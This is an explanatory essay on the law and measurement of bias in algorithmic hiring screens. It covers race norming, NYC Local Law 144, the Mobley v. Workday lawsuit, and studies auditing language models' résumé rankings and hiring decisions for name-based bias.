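In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice known as race norming. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision doesn't list age or disability, which other laws cover.

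This bars US employers from using separate hiring cut-offs for groups defined by those traits, even though that method has the best experimental record. Whether the law allows other methods depends on when they use group data. The assessments below assume that an algorithmic screen counts as an employment-related test.

| Method | When it uses the applicant's group | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
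| Separate cut-offs, or random reversals by group | When deciding | Banned |
| A final layer that adjusts scores by group | When deciding | Almost certainly banned |
| Group membership as a model input | When deciding | Probably unlawful |
| Cut-offs based on a guess at the group | Indirectly, when deciding | Doubtful |
| Fairness penalties, reweighting and caps | In training only | Unsettled, but easier to defend |
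| New features, or a new cut-off for everyone | Only to check results | Generally lawful if fixed in advance |

An employer that trained a model with a fairness penalty could argue that it designed a better test and applied the same test to everyone. A critic could reply that the employer chose the model's weights with race in mind, so race still affected the results.

Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it is legally safer for an employer to test for gaps while designing a screen than to change the results afterwards. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that few minority candidates would be promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well, and that fear of a lawsuit could excuse it only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose.

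The ban can also protect the group with the lower base rate. In the bell-curve example, the "common cut-off" is the rule that breaks the ban, because it requires a higher test result from Group B. Congress was mainly concerned with adjustments that favoured minorities, but the ban also prohibits an employer from requiring a higher test result from Group B on the grounds that fewer of its members are qualified.

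### Enforcement in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases (Executive Order 14281). The order didn't change the Civil Rights Act or the court decisions interpreting it, so applicants can still sue, but they now have less help from federal agencies. Private lawsuits and state laws therefore matter more.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, summarises several of these laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Under Connecticut's SB 5, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim from October 2026. SB 5 covers tools whose scores, rankings or recommendations are a substantial factor in a decision. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but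 doesn't have to. Employers' fuller duties to tell applicants about these tools begin in October 2027.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could lawfully use the equalised screen under the law as long as it published the 0.70 ratio. The law doesn't require error rates, or any figures for age or disability.

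Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, so providers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Where appropriate, they must also tell employers how well the system performs for particular groups. This could include error rates, but the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set these duties to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

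### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US lawsuit over algorithmic screening shows how hard it is for applicants to obtain even data on selection rates. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to HR Dive, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools, and was rejected each time. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated. He and three other plaintiffs now allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

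On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims against Workday to continue. She held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a reason to reject people. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. In July, a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's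 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company denies that it does, saying in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools consider only qualifications, do not make hiring decisions and undergo rigorous testing.

The plaintiffs can't check those tests. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which it did not legally control. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged.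 This is sensible advice for a defendant, but following it may keep the best evidence about a screen from the applicants it rejected.

Workday cited the missing data on November 10, 2026, when it asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it. The court will hear the motion on March 9, 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants.

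Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at either kind of employer. A comparison would need separate rejection rates for older and younger applicants at each kind.

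### Résumé rankings and chance

Researchers who can't obtain applicants' records can test a model on résumés they write or alter. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three language models to rank real résumés against real job descriptions in nine occupations. They added 80 names that suggested Black or white men or women, so equally qualified candidates differed only by name. The models significantly favored white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

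Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the results because percentages like these don't show how large the gaps were. They had also reviewed earlier research on hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 sets of results had no estimate of uncertainty. For one model, they took the top 50 candidates in each ranking and compared the selection rates for Black and white men by dividing the lower rate by the higher.

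| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.763 | 0.759 to 0.768 |
| Rankings with a ratio below 0.80 | 55.4% | 54.1% to 56.7% |
| Rankings with a ratio below 0.666 | 20.7% | 19.7% to 21.8% |

The choice of threshold matters far more than sampling error. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the chance of harm could range from about 20% to 57%, depending on what counts as discrimination.

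Even that range is hard to interpret, because chance alone can produce low ratios. If an employer filled 50 places by tossing a fair coin to choose between two groups of equal size, the ratio would average 0.81 and would fall below 0.80 about 48% of the time, not much less than the 55% in the table. This comparison is rough because the actual rankings weren't coin tosses, but it shows why an audit needs a baseline for chance. The ratio also ignores which group did better, so the original finding that the models favoured white names about ten times as often as Black ones is stronger evidence of racial bias than the ratios are.

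### Separating qualifications from other causes

Matched résumés remove differences in qualifications, whereas a disparate-impact case often depends on how much of a gap those differences explain. Yu and colleagues tried to measure this with 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They used US population statistics to set realistic relationships between sex, race, age, education, experience, name and home state. Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided the average gap between two groups into three parts:

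total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and state count as proxies. The effect of better qualifications might depend on the name on the résumé, so the researchers estimate it twice, once with each group's typical proxies, and average the two estimates.

They tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. The patterns they highlight include the following.

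| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and proxies both affected scores | 53 of 120 |
| Only qualifications did | 6 of 120 |
| Only proxies did | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving almost no total gap | 6 of 120 |
| A direct effect appeared although the résumé had no photo and did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |

The cancelling cases are the best argument for the method. If a model directly adds three points to men's scores, but women's better qualifications add three to theirs, comparing averages shows no gap. The six "only qualifications" and six "only proxies" cases are less informative because, with 95% confidence intervals, about six of 120 tests would show an effect by chance even if none existed.

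The direct effects are puzzling because everything on a text résumé was generated from the listed characteristics. Once name, state, education, experience and age are held fixed, the résumé contains no other information about the person's sex. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model infers sex from names or education, but by their own definitions that would be an indirect effect. A likely explanation is that their estimates group detailed characteristics, such as thousands of different names, into broad categories, so that some of the effect of a name is counted as direct.

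Deciding whether a trait is a qualification or a proxy is also a legal judgement. An employer would still have to prove that years of experience matter for the job. The disability claim against Workday concerns career gaps, which reduce a candidate's years of experience and may also reveal an illness.

### Decisions by AI agents

*AgentFairBench* tests models' decisions about people rather than their statements about them. It uses profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and gives each profile six names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. It covers 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the prompt, the model had to decide directly, reason first, imagine a debate between two reviewers or say whether it needed more information. The models made each decision in a single response without tools, so the results are weak evidence about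 agents that carry out long tasks.

Models often give the same applicant different scores when the question is repeated. The highest and lowest of six random scores are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. If repeated answers differ by 4 points on average, six names would therefore give a spread of about 9 points without any bias. An earlier draft of the study found that the spread across the six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated answers and interpreted this as bias, but nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

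The final version compares the spread with six repeated draws and separately tests whether some names consistently score lower. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a consistent difference, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The designers warn that their test detects a difference but does not establish which group is the outlier, and that they used only five names per group.

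Only one combination failed the four-fifths rule. Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each group had 24 profiles with two answers per profile, so the model advanced 24 of 48 times for one group and 31 of 48 for the other, and a few different answers would have changed the result.

The study could reliably detect large effects but not moderate ones. For hiring, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's random variation, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. For lending and triage, the chances were 92% for the larger shift and 48% for the smaller one. The designers recommend 36 profiles with three answers each, which would detect the smaller shift about 97% of the time.

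### Which audits can measure error rates

Matched profiles reveal something about error rates even when nobody knows who is qualified. If the profiles are identical apart from the name, the same share is qualified in every group. With *p* as that share,

selection gap = *p* × TPR gap + (1 − *p*) × FPR gap.

The selection gap is therefore a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps. Sonnet's 14.6-point gap on these profiles means at least one of its error rates differed by 14.6 points or more between the two groups, but it doesn't show which one. Error rates can also differ when the selection gap is zero, because the two error-rate gaps can cancel out.

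*AgentFairBench* could in principle also measure error rates, because its designers labelled each profile as a clear yes, a clear no or borderline. Experts agreed with 40 of the 48 labels. But the clear cases were too easy to produce many errors in hiring, where the main model advanced 99.3% of the clear yeses and 0.2% of the clear noes. It advanced about half of the borderline applicants, for whom there is no agreed right answer.

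| Audit | What it compares | Can it measure error-rate gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates, or shares above the median score | No |
| Wilson and Caliskan, and the reanalysis | Rankings of equally qualified candidates | Only indirectly |
| *PopResume* | Average scores, divided by cause | No |
| *AgentFairBench* | Decisions and scores for matched profiles | Only indirectly, as published |
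| Castleman and colleagues' résumé pairs | Choices where one candidate is better qualified | Yes, for easy comparisons |
| An employer's trial of randomly chosen rejected applicants | Decisions and later job performance | Yes, if performance ratings are fair |
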